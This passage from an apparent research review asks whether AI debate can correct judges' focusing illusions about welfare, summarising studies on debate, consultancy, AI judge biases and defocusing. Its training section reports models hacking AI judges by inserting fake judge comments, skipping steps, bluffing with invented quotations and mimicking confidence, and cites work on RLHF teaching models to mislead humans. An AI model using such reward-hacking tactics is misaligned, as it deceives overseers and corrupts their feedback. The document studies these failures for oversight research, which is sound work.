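| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84 | 74 |
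| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78 | 80 |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88 | 78 |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* | GPT-4 Turbo | AI models | 76 | 54 |

In the earlier study, debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing, partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers and so did little to mislead judges as a consultant. The later study had the model write up to 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive one. AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

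Michael and colleagues also labelled the causes of judges' mistakes in debates and consultancies. The label closest to a focusing illusion, that the dishonest debater or consultant had played to a false intuition of the judge's, applied to 29 percent of failed debates and 24 percent of failed consultancies. That is about 7 of all 154 debates and 6 of all 96 consultancies, so having an opponent made little difference to how often this happened. Access to evidence differed more. In about 13 consultancies, the judge never got the key passage from a dishonest consultant, whereas an opposing debater who has read the story can quote it, though honest debaters didn't always choose the best evidence. The numbers are small and a verdict could have several labels, but debate seems to have helped mainly by revealing evidence and less by correcting intuitions.

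If so, debate should help less when the judge has all the evidence from the start. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, with AI models as both debaters and judges. In three, only the debaters could read the source text. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge saw the same material as the debaters but was usually a weaker model.

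Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy in both kinds of task. When the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, debate also beat the more demanding baseline of letting the judge answer alone, with every judge except the weakest. But all the judges did best when they could read the text themselves. On the text-only tasks without a hidden source, debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate than it was alone, made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made the weakest judge less accurate. It also made Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate when the debaters were copies of the same model. Three rounds of debate were no better than one.

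The government official choosing a town is more like a judge from whom no text is hidden. Statistics on weather, vacancies and waiting times are public, and the official may have read them all before the debate begins.

Kenton and colleagues did find an advantage for debate in some comparisons, which included only cases where a debater or consultant was defending the answer it would have given if asked directly. When that answer was wrong, judges were much more likely to notice in a debate than in a consultancy, though debate also made them a little less likely to accept a right answer. An opponent may therefore be most useful when an AI adviser sincerely recommends the worse town.

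### Judges who already hold an opinion

The judges in the story experiments started with no view about the answer, but a judge choosing between the towns may already overrate the coast, as the students in the California experiment did. The opponent then has to change the judge's mind.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested judges with strong prior beliefs. The human judges were 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged whether factual claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones, before and after three rounds with either two AI debaters or one AI consultant. The debaters and consultant were all versions of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources, and the consultant argued for the truth half of the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind. The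 team also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

People were right in 70.1 percent of debate sessions and 60.0 percent of consultancy sessions. Debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 points among people with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7 among sceptics, which could be due to chance (p = 0.2). Accuracy rose by about 7 points after debates in both groups. The lead was smaller among sceptics because consultancy raised their accuracy by 5 points, while it lowered the accuracy of people with mainstream beliefs by 7.5 points.

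The published percentages and session counts also make it possible to work out how often people changed their minds in each direction.

| Change of mind | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, right at the end | 45% | 46% |
| Right at first, wrong at the end | 15% | 31% |

Debate corrected mistakes no more often than consultancy did. Its whole advantage came from protecting people who were already right.

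The consultancy sessions help explain this. When the judge was wrong and the consultant argued for the truth, the judge switched to the right answer in 75 percent of sessions. When the judge was right and the consultant argued for the opposite, the judge abandoned the right answer in 51 percent. An opponent weakens both kinds of persuasion. In debates, judges corrected their mistakes in only 45 percent of sessions and abandoned right answers in only 15 percent. False persuasion weakened more, so truth did have an advantage. But someone who holds a mistaken view is better off hearing only from an honest adviser, if there is some way to know which adviser is honest.

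Whether this helps the inland town depends on where the judge's error comes from. If the judge has no preference until the coastal debater describes the February seafront, an opponent may well prevent the mistake. But if most judges already prefer the coast, the opponent has to change their minds. If every member of a large panel started out wrong and debate corrected 45 percent of them, the majority would still choose the coast. People who were very confident in a wrong answer about COVID-19 were even harder to correct, and only a third changed their minds after a debate.

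Judges can also be biased towards the AI system itself. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people use a model to answer four difficult questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always, and its answer was right on three of the four questions. Everyone could question the model freely, but half first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers.

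People who read both arguments were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the others, but the difference was not significant. Anyone who accepted all of the model's answers would have been right 75 percent of the time. Reading both arguments did help when the model was wrong, but Recchia and colleagues found this in an analysis they had not planned in advance.

The arguments seem to have made people more cautious in general. The odds people gave to the model's answer rose about threefold over the session among those who had read the arguments, compared with about fivefold among those who had not. Recchia and colleagues had expected the arguments to help people distinguish the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but they found no significant sign of this in how people changed their probabilities. General caution is useful when the model is wrong but harmful when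 it is right. People who had read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities overall. If a judge came away from a debate about the towns trusting both sides a little less, they would have no better idea of how much the weather matters.

In a second experiment, 106 freelancers had about 20 minutes per question to check the model's answers online. Half of them also received a list of points to research, written by the same model. The list did not help, as people with it scored 73 percent and people without it scored 74 percent. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Checking whether the coast has milder winters could similarly make a judge more confident in a wrong answer, because the judge would find that it does.

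The conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), describes the experiment with arguments for both answers as preliminary. It notes that debates with several rounds were not tested and that the results provide little evidence about the promise of oversight methods in general. Participants read two opposing arguments, but neither side replied to the other, so no one told them which of the true points was unimportant.

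### The last word on moral questions

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a welfare question by using questions without an agreed answer. Most of the 145 questions were moral dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to drive their brother home from hospital after minor surgery, but is then offered a ticket to a concert they have dreamed of since childhood. Four AI models debated each other in every pairing, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winner.

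Some debates were simultaneous, so neither side saw the other's latest argument before writing its own. In the others, the debaters took turns, and the second debater always had the last word. The second debater won significantly more than half of these debates in five of the six pairings. Kenton and colleagues had compared the same two formats and found no significant difference in accuracy. The results could both be right, because a judge who can check a calculation has less reason to be swayed by the last speaker than one who is deciding between a promise and a concert. If so, speaking order would probably matter more in a debate about the two towns than in one about mathematics.

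But the second debater may also have had the easier side. The first debater chose which answer to defend after reading a description of the judge, and the second debater had to take the remaining side. Carro and colleagues wrote the description so that the judge would seem to disagree with the model's own views, and the models often switched to the side the judge seemed to favor. The real judge, however, wasn't told to play the character in the description. The first debater may therefore have been appealing to an imaginary judge while its opponent defended the answer that most models, perhaps including the real judge, already preferred. The experiment can't separate this effect from the advantage of the last word.

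The judge chose the same answer to a given question in about 85 percent of debates on average, even though the debaters changed, which suggests that it had leanings of its own. A judge this stable is hard to manipulate, but it would be just as hard to correct if it started out weighing the considerations wrongly. Because the questions had no agreed answers, Carro and colleagues could not measure accuracy, so it is unknown whether the debates improved or worsened the judge's verdicts.

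Carro and colleagues also found that models were more persuasive when they defended the answer they had favoured before the debate, and take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. For the towns, this tendency helps the judge only if the models' beliefs about well-being are correct. If both debaters believe that a mild climate makes people much happier, the one arguing for the coast is sincere and may be more persuasive.

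### From facts to welfare

None of these experiments asked judges to decide which option would leave people better off, although the dilemmas used by Carro and colleagues came closest. The experiments also didn't vary which true difference between the options a debater emphasised while keeping the rest of the debate the same. They therefore don't directly measure whether an opponent can correct a focusing illusion.

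There is still a reasonable case for applying the results to welfare. In the story experiments, dishonest debaters could support their claims only with genuine quotations, so they too had to persuade judges with selected true evidence. Michael and colleagues left out questions that people could answer from one or two sentences, because a single quotation might have settled them. Judges still usually reached the right answer. So an opponent can often counter an unrepresentative quotation with a better one.

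This works because the story contains the answer to the question. Once the judge has seen enough of the text, the dishonest debater has to explain away the passages that contradict the wrong answer. In the debate about the towns, nothing contradicts the statement that the coast is warmer in January. The inland debater can add that there are more jobs inland, but a town can have more jobs and still be worse overall. In the notation used earlier, an opponent in a story debate corrects the judge's d's, while the inland debater has to correct the w's.

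Debate may make the problem worse in one respect. Michael and colleagues noticed that debaters quoted less evidence per round than consultants, and they suggest that judges treat a claim as more reliable if the opponent fails to refute it. This is a sensible way to decide whether a claim is true, but if the inland debater leaves the temperatures unchallenged because they are correct, the judge may take the silence as agreement that they are also important.

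The inland debater could cite surveys of people who already live in the two towns. These would be evidence about residents' lives as a whole, so the judge would not have to add up separate advantages. If residents of both towns were equally satisfied, as students were in California and the Midwest, the coastal debater would have to explain why the milder winters had made no difference. The debate could then resemble the experiments on factual questions, with the inland debater quoting residents where debaters in those experiments quoted a story.

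The coastal debater could reply that people who hate the cold had already left the inland town, that satisfaction ratings leave out daily discomfort, or that the resettled families have more young children than the residents do. Each point might be true and relevant. The surveys would narrow the disagreement, but the judge would still have to decide how far the residents' experience applies to these families, and that again depends on what the judge is paying attention to.

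Judges of factual debates can also learn from their mistakes. Michael and colleagues told judges the right answer after every debate so that they could adjust, and their two best judges made no errors in a combined 36 human debates. Judges of welfare debates get no such feedback, so they could repeatedly put too much weight on climate without finding out.

Rahman and colleagues had two AI models classify the persuasion strategies used in the COVID-19 sessions. The debaters relied mostly on conflicting evidence, which both models detected for 67 percent of the claims, and rarely told stories or appealed to empathy. That may be because the question was whether a claim was true. In a debate about where people should live, by contrast, a debater would naturally describe something like a family scraping ice off a car. The COVID-19 sessions provide little evidence about whether an opponent can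 undo the effect of such a description.

The question itself can also favor one side. In the story experiments, the judge had to find the answer that the question's author had marked as correct. But when someone asks an AI system a real question, what the question means depends on that person's situation and values. Michael and colleagues warn that debaters might persuade the judge to accept a framing that leads to an answer against the judge's own interests. The coastal debater could do this by suggesting that the decision is really about where the families would rather wake up in February. If the judge agrees, the inland debater can lose the debate even after winning every later exchange about jobs.

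Finally, more skilful debaters may not help as much with welfare as they did with the stories, where skill made debate more accurate because it helped debaters more when they were defending the right answer. Kenton and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern in tasks with a hidden text and no clear trend in tasks without one. For the two towns, the effect of skill depends on whether debaters improve more at making January vivid or at explaining why January matters less than it seems. Nobody has measured this, but making January vivid seems easier to learn.

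## What AI debaters, judges and assistants add

Most debaters in the experiments described so far were people, or AI models that nobody had trained against the judge. A model in training can face the same judge thousands of times, so it has far more chances than a trial lawyer to learn that it can win by talking about January.

### How training finds what sways the judge

Suppose the coast's debater is still in training and writes several arguments for the coast in each round. The judge votes on them, and each argument's reward is the share of the votes it wins. An update then makes the debater more likely to write arguments like those with above-average rewards and less likely to write arguments like the others.

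Say that two of eight arguments describe a February morning on the seafront and win 75 percent of the votes. The other six discuss rents, schools and clinics and win 50 percent, so the average reward is 0.5625. In a common training method, used for instance by Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, each argument's score is

(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

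The standard deviation here is about 0.108, so the seafront arguments score about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. The model will write about the seafront more often in the next round.

The scores would be the same if the seafront arguments won only 52 percent of the votes, because the standard deviation would shrink in proportion. Real votes are noisy, so a slight preference would take longer to have an effect, but a focusing illusion would not average out over many rounds.

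The calculation does not depend on what the model intends. Kenton and colleagues, in their 2026 experiments with Alice and Bob, told Alice to give wrong answers, and at first she did. But wrong answers earned less reward, and training brought her to about the same peak accuracy as in runs without that instruction. They told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but he earned more reward when Alice lost, and by late in training he rarely conceded. An instruction not to exaggerate the importance of the weather might lose its effect in the same way.

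Alice chooses her answer as well as her argument, so if arguing for the coast wins more often, she also learns to recommend the coast. A government that asked her after training would get that recommendation without hearing from Bob.

### What an opponent changes during training

For comparison, Kenton and colleagues also trained Alice against the judge alone, using competition mathematics problems. The judge could solve about two-thirds of them itself. Alice solved slightly fewer at first but soon solved more. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

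Alice's accuracy rose briefly and then fell, while her reward kept rising. She learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic, and was doing so about 90 percent of the time by 30 percent of the way through training. She also wrote in an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared some problems flawed. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

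With Bob in the game, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The table gives her best accuracy on new problems.

| What determined Alice's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The right answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the right answers. That gain is only two points, and Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. Without an answer key, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. Welfare questions have no answer key, so this stability would be especially valuable there.

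Bob had to learn alongside Alice, because in preliminary runs with a critic that did not learn, debate did no better than the judge alone. The judge's ability also mattered. When the researchers turned off its hidden reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, Alice on her own fooled it sooner, and Bob began to bluff by inventing quotations and falsely claiming that Alice had misread the question. Allowing Alice a rebuttal raised her accuracy nearly to its level in debates with the ordinary judge.

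The researchers also tried showing the judge two solutions side by side without a critic, a comparison like the choice between two towns. Alice learned to fool the judge even faster than with one solution, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.

In another test, Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded for it, but made slow progress when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. An inland debater might likewise know that the weather matters little and still struggle to persuade the judge.

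In mathematics, Bob can often point to a faulty step. But Kenton and colleagues warn that on subjective questions, an LLM judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from merely plausible arguments.

### Word limits and their cost

Kenton and colleagues think debate training with current models will probably teach the players to hack the judge unless something restricts them. They report that accuracy collapsed in the early runs that Bob dominated with long critiques. Bob also has the advantage of seeing Alice's solution before he writes, while she has to write one that will survive any attack.

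The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on critiques and rebuttals, with a penalty that grew with the excess. This kept the game balanced, but at 150 words Bob, the critic, used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, though Alice's accuracy held steady. In a separate project by Wells and colleagues, discussed by Kenton and colleagues, solutions became more accurate during debate training, but the critic still learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

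The limits may also prevent a critic with only 150 words from explaining a subtle error clearly, even when a longer explanation would help the judge.

In a debate about the towns, this burden would probably fall mainly on the inland debater. "On the coast, the children could play outside in February" takes ten words. Describing six small advantages and explaining why people stop noticing the weather could take most of the 150 words. A word limit would stop a debater from winning through length alone, but it favours the side with one large advantage, as does the limit on turns in Kovařík and Carey's model.

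### When a critic helps a weak judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* studied single verdicts, without training. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a copy of that model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The table compares debate with consultancy and gives the gain in macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the correct verdict had checked the solution themselves.

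| Debater and judge | Gain from debate, in points | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, though the one for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* concludes that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. This is a hypothesis that fits the results from only five pairings. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and rebuttals made no measurable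 difference.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a case in which the critic succeeded. The task was to build a tree, a branching network, with n points and a required total s for the sizes of all its branches. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposed program rejected only totals below n. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs, got the right results and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that a tree with three points must have a total of at least 5, but the program would try to build one with a total of 3. The judge checked this and changed its verdict.

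Elasky and colleagues describe the judge's original mistake as checking inside the proposer's frame. A judge makes the same kind of mistake by deciding for the coast after confirming that the coastal debater quoted both towns' January temperatures correctly. But the inland debater has no counterexample as decisive as the tree with three points. And if the critic overrates sunshine as much as the judge does, the first condition fails, because the critic is no better than the judge at telling which town is better.

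### Is it the judge or the gap?

Kenton and colleagues suggest that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model in training. Wang tested whether the difference in ability sets the pace or whether the judge's own ability matters more. He trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems, using various judges that answered only yes or no. The depth of hacking is

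h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀),

where F₀ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted before training and F is the share it accepted later. With the smaller model and the best judge, F rose from 0.16 to 0.47, so h was about 0.37. With the weakest judges, h came close to 1.

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training accepted fewer wrong answers later. The rank correlation between this ability and h was −0.69 across 12 pairings of model and judge. The evidence went against the idea that the gap between judge and model determines how quickly the judge succumbs. In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger lead over its model succumbed 3.5 times sooner than a better judge with a smaller lead. But 12 pairings are too few to separate the effect of a judge's ability from that of its lead. In nearly all of them, the judge was also at least as large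 as the model, whereas oversight researchers worry about debates in which the judge is smaller.

Models this small are very unlikely to be planning to deceive anyone, but their answers became more convincing without becoming more correct. With one 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of the smaller model's answers that the judge accepted rose from 57 to 91 percent, while the share that were correct fell from 33 to 25 percent. One wrong answer that the best judge accepted is correct in every step except the last, which gives the sum of 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41.

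If the judge's own ability matters most, a stronger model should judge better, but only if it is stronger on the question being judged. A model that excels at mathematics but overestimates the importance of climate, as people do, would still be a poor judge of where families should live.

### How AI judges differ from people

In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models rate 631 debate speeches, each already rated from 1 to 5 by 15 people. The stronger models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to machine-written ones. One large model gave speeches by human experts about 4, as people did. It gave speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5, almost two points below the human ratings. Agreement on rankings is encouraging for debate, where the judge only has to pick a winner, but it doesn't show that either people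 or models weigh the content correctly.

Some well-known faults of AI judges have become less severe. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) changed details that should not affect which of two answers is better, and counted how many more verdicts changed than when a judge saw the same prompt twice. Swapping the order of the answers changed an extra 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for two judges from 2024, but at most 6 for five judges from 2026. The advantage of speaking last that Carro and colleagues found with an older judge might therefore be smaller today, although swapping two finished answers differs from letting one debater reply to the other.

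Other faults have changed direction or persisted. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while the 2026 judges punished it, even in the better answer. Emotional tone and invented citations still affected the 2026 judges' decisions. Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 99 to 42 percent. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop.

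*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) had 20 models act as jurors in simulated criminal trials and found that emotional statements by defendants could hurt their case. An AI judge might therefore punish a debater who praises the seafront emotionally. But a table of January temperatures, which has no emotional tone, could still lead the judge to give climate too much weight.

Replacing one AI judge with a panel may not help much, because Lukassen and colleagues found that the typed models and the 2026 judges tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts. Among the typed models, close calls were the easiest to change. In most tests, irrelevant details reversed 30 percent of verdicts given with less than 60 percent confidence, but only 3 percent of those given with more than 90 percent. Some details also shifted a probability by more than 0.10 without changing the verdict.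 Lukassen and colleagues point out that such shifts matter too if the probability serves as the reward in training. The model can then learn to include irrelevant details before they have won it any debates.

The judge's stated reasons may not reveal the problem. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that judges favoured answers labelled as recent, and that GPT-4o favoured answers labelled as coming from an expert, but their explanations rarely mentioned the labels. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that seven of eight models gave lower scores when shown information about earlier attempts and their scores. A judge could similarly choose the coast because of the weather but explain the verdict in terms of the families' overall quality of life.

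### AI judgments of people's lives

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI judge has a focusing illusion about welfare, though some recent studies come close. Such a test would have to draw the judge's attention to one true difference between two lives and see whether its verdict on who is better off changes.

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12. They fitted the ratings with curves in which the strength of feeling is proportional to

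xʳ,

where x is the sum of money. In two models that rated each sum separately, r was about 0.2, so winning £10 would feel only about 1.6 times as good as winning £1. When the same models rated all the sums together, r was about 0.95, and £10 would feel about nine times as good.

This resembles Hsee and Zhang's experiment on book sales, in which people saw larger differences when they compared outcomes side by side. An AI judge that compares two towns may exaggerate differences of degree in the same way. But Marks and Vollberg asked the models about their own feelings, not about other people's lives. The separate ratings aren't necessarily right either, since they were much less sensitive to the size of the sum than people's choices usually are.

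*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee et al., 2025) provides more direct evidence about the weights. The researchers gave four models information about people from 64 countries, such as their income, health and employment, and compared the models' predictions with the life satisfaction those people reported. All four models exaggerated the harm of unemployment and poor health, and three exaggerated the benefit of education. All four underestimated how much income and a sense of freedom matter. Ordinary regression predicted life satisfaction better than any of the models.

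In the earlier notation, these models have the wrong w's even when they receive correct facts and no debater is trying to influence them. But this isn't necessarily a focusing illusion, because the models saw each person's whole profile and nobody varied which part stood out. Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute the errors partly to associations in the models' training text, which often presents education as a mark of success, for example. The errors also wouldn't always favour the coast, since a judge that exaggerates the harm of unemployment would lean towards the inland town, where there are more jobs. And these models were small or older, so current ones may have different w's.

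A more recent model is good at predicting which lives people would choose. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and a broad sample of Americans to read pairs of life stories and choose the life they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. They estimate that the model identified the majority's preference in 86 to 92 percent of pairs.

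A judge that reproduces people's choices this well is useful to a government that wants to respect their preferences, but it may also reproduce their mistakes about what makes a life go well. The students in the California experiment, for example, would presumably have preferred life in a sunny place for the same reason that they overestimated Californians' satisfaction.

### Assistants that choose what the judge sees

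An AI assistant can cause a focusing illusion without arguing for either side. In the earlier example, the coast's better climate is worth 0.15 and the inland town has six advantages worth 0.05 each. If an assistant lists the three largest differences between the towns, the judge sees 0.15 for the coast and 0.10 for the inland town. The judge picks the coast, even though everything on the list is true and the judge gives each item its proper weight. If the assistant instead groups the six advantages under "daily life", the judge sees 0.15 against 0.30 and picks the inland town.

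*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) measured how often models' summaries change a text's emphasis. On average, the models changed the framing, measured by positive or negative tone, in 21.86 percent of cases. In 5.94 percent, the summary gave too much space to the beginning of the text. If an assistant summarised the debate about the towns, a debater who opened with the weather might gain a little. The study didn't measure readers' decisions, so it doesn't show how often such changes would alter a verdict.

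A critique directs attention more openly, by telling the judge where to look for a fault. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites earlier research in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. A critic of the coastal argument could point out that it never mentions jobs, but one that questioned the temperature figures would keep the judge thinking about temperature.

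The benefit also depends on how much the judge relies on the assistant. UK AISI lists as an open question whether people tend to rely on AI assistance too little or too much, given its accuracy, and refers researchers to 2024 work by Bridgers and colleagues. People seem able to do both. Shi and colleagues' participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when they had help, while Recchia and colleagues' participants rejected some of the AI's right answers.

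An AI judge can also rely on a critic too little. In a case that Elasky and colleagues describe, the critic noticed that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge rejected the objection after wrongly stating that the program had a special rule for zero.

Without feedback on which town was better, a judge could go on relying on a misleading summary indefinitely.

### Persuasive and accurate are different things

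AI models can already write very persuasive text. In a study by Sternlicht and colleagues, the best AI judges rated speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of human expert debaters. The ratings measured how well each speech supported its side, not its accuracy. They may also partly reflect a preference among AI models for text written by other models.

Training a model on people's verdicts can make its answers more persuasive without making them more accurate, as training on an AI judge's verdicts did in Wang's experiments. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Wen and colleagues, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which found that training on human feedback can encourage convincing but factually flawed answers.

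The coastal debater's statements are all true, so to detect a focusing illusion, researchers would have to measure whether the verdict is accurate, not just whether each statement is.

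## Ways to widen the judge's attention

Judges can try to correct a focusing illusion themselves, whatever the debaters do. Researchers have mostly tested defocusing, which means thinking about the rest of a person's life before judging how well off they are. Most of these experiments are about football games, illnesses and buses, and none involves a debate.

### Describing an ordinary day

In *Focalism*, Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) asked 88 college football fans to predict how happy they would be after their team won or lost a game one or two months away. About half of the fans first filled in a seemingly unrelated questionnaire about a day shortly after the game. They estimated how long they would spend on ten activities, such as classes, meals and studying, and wrote down what they would be doing in each hour of that day. Compared with the other fans, they expected the result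 to affect their happiness less over the next three days and expected to think about it less. The two groups' predictions for the day of the game were about the same.

The more moderate predictions were probably closer to the truth. In a later season, fans were no happier on the Monday or Tuesday after a win than after a loss. When some of them listed what they had been thinking about that day, only 3 of their 283 answers mentioned the game.

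In one study, Wilson and colleagues compared how people predicted they would feel with how they later felt. The table shows the predicted and actual changes from earlier happiness, on a nine-point scale, for 27 fans whose team won.

| Group | Predicted change, day after a win | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| No diary | 1.43 | −0.14 |
| Diary | 0.08 | −0.54 |

The average error was 1.57 points without the diary and 0.62 with it, a reduction of about 60 percent. But with so few people, the difference was only marginally significant (p = .10).

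In another study, students imagined that the United States had won a war against Iraq. Those who first described a typical weekday predicted that their happiness would rise by 1.08 points, compared with 2.16 for the others. In a study about a fatal accident in space, a diary of neutral activities such as cooking worked as well as one that included pleasant and unpleasant activities. Wilson and colleagues concluded that the diary reminds people that other things will distract them from the event. But the diary did not significantly change how much participants expected to think about those things.

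A diary might therefore reduce a judge's attention to the weather without increasing attention to jobs. If it removed 60 percent of the excess weight from a judge who gives climate 2.5 times its proper weight, the inland town would still win in the earlier calculation. But a diary may help less with climate than with a football result, because a cold winter affects some of the activities in the diary, while a football result changes little about the rest of the day.

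### When thinking about more of life doesn't help

Defocusing has worked badly for illness and disability, which affect even more of the day. In *Do Nonpatients Underestimate the Quality of Life Associated with Chronic Health Conditions*, Ubel, Loewenstein and colleagues (2001) asked members of the public to imagine paraplegia, partial blindness or the loss of a leg below the knee. Participants rated their quality of life with the condition after considering how it would affect many areas of life, and in some versions they also rated it beforehand. Across three experiments and ten versions of the questionnaire, the exercise significantly raised ratings only once, and only slightly. Ubel and colleagues could not establish that a focusing illusion contributes much to the gap between patients' ratings and other people's.

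In the doctoral thesis *Predicting the Impact of Health States on Well-being*, Walsh (2009) reports that the exercise made predictions more extreme. Walsh suggests that because people can easily imagine a serious illness affecting work, travel and friendships, a list of activities may give them more harms to think about. The result doesn't rule out a focusing illusion, because the exercise may have kept people's attention on the disability.

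The same thing could happen with the two towns. A judge who goes through a family's day might imagine ice on the car at breakfast, a cold walk to school and children stuck indoors after lunch. To widen the judge's attention, the exercise also has to bring to mind the hours that the weather hardly affects.

Having people describe a life in their own words may help. Walsh mentions an experiment by Ayton, Pott and Elwakili in which people made less extreme predictions about living with HIV after considering a day in the life of someone who had it. In *Counteracting the focusing illusion*, Pedersen, Kristensson and Friman asked car users to predict how satisfied they would be with public transport. Estimating the time they spent on ten activities chosen by the researchers did not raise their predictions. In a second study, people listed their own everyday activities and the time each took. They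 then predicted higher satisfaction with the frequency of services, the number of free seats and the condition of the vehicles than people who had not done the exercise.

It's odd that these particular ratings rose. Remembering that dinner and work will stay the same is a reason to think that taking the bus will matter less to life as a whole, but not that the seats are better. Perhaps the exercise made people more favourable towards public transport in general. If so, a similar exercise could make a judge think better of a town's climate or job market without improving the weights the judge gives them.

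In *Sawang-sinawang*, Hikmiah and Rahajeng (2020) compared the effects of three exercises on Indonesian students who imagined that an accident had left them permanently disabled. The students then rated their quality of life from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (perfect health).

| Exercise | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Name three things that would get worse, three that would stay the same and three that would get better | 49.88 |
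| Rate the effect on eight everyday activities, such as paying bills or watching television | 44.95 |
| Rate the effect on the five activities that took the most time yesterday | 39.59 |

Only the difference between the highest and lowest averages was significant. Since every student did one of the exercises, the results can't show whether any exercise raised ratings. The first exercise also required students to name three improvements, which may have encouraged higher ratings whether or not they were more accurate. Giving a debate judge the same instruction would also mean assuming that each town has as many advantages as disadvantages.

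### Does the diary do anything special?

Sevdalis and Harvey (2009), in *Reducing the impact bias in judgments of post-decisional affect*, offer another explanation for the effect of diaries. They argue that any extra task interferes with judging a feeling, so people answer closer to the middle of the scale.

In the experiments, students recalled a decision they regretted and rated their regret from 1 to 5. Before rating it, some wrote down what else had been happening in their lives at the time of the decision, and others solved easy anagrams. The last experiment added a group that only rated their current mood, before and after recalling the decision.

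| Task | Regret, second experiment | Regret, third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.31 | 4.14 |
| Diary | 3.69 | 2.52 |
| Anagrams | 3.59 | 3.00 |
| Mood ratings only | not tested | 2.91 |

Solving anagrams reduced regret about as much as the diary did, though anagrams contain no information about the rest of people's lives. In the third experiment, both groups also rated their moods, and neither reported significantly less regret than people who had only rated their moods. The anagrams did not improve people's moods, and the diary did not make them feel less responsible for the decision.

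The explanation matters because the judge has to choose between two towns. Let J be the rating a judge would give a town without interference, and m the middle of the scale. If an extra task pulls ratings towards the middle, the judge reports

R = m + λ(J − m),

where λ is between 0 and 1. The difference between the ratings of the two towns is then

R(coast) − R(inland) = λ[J(coast) − J(inland)].

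A task that works only by interference could correct an exaggerated estimate of how much better the coast is, but a judge who wrongly prefers the coast will still prefer it. Genuine defocusing could reverse the verdict by changing how much weight the judge gives climate compared with jobs.

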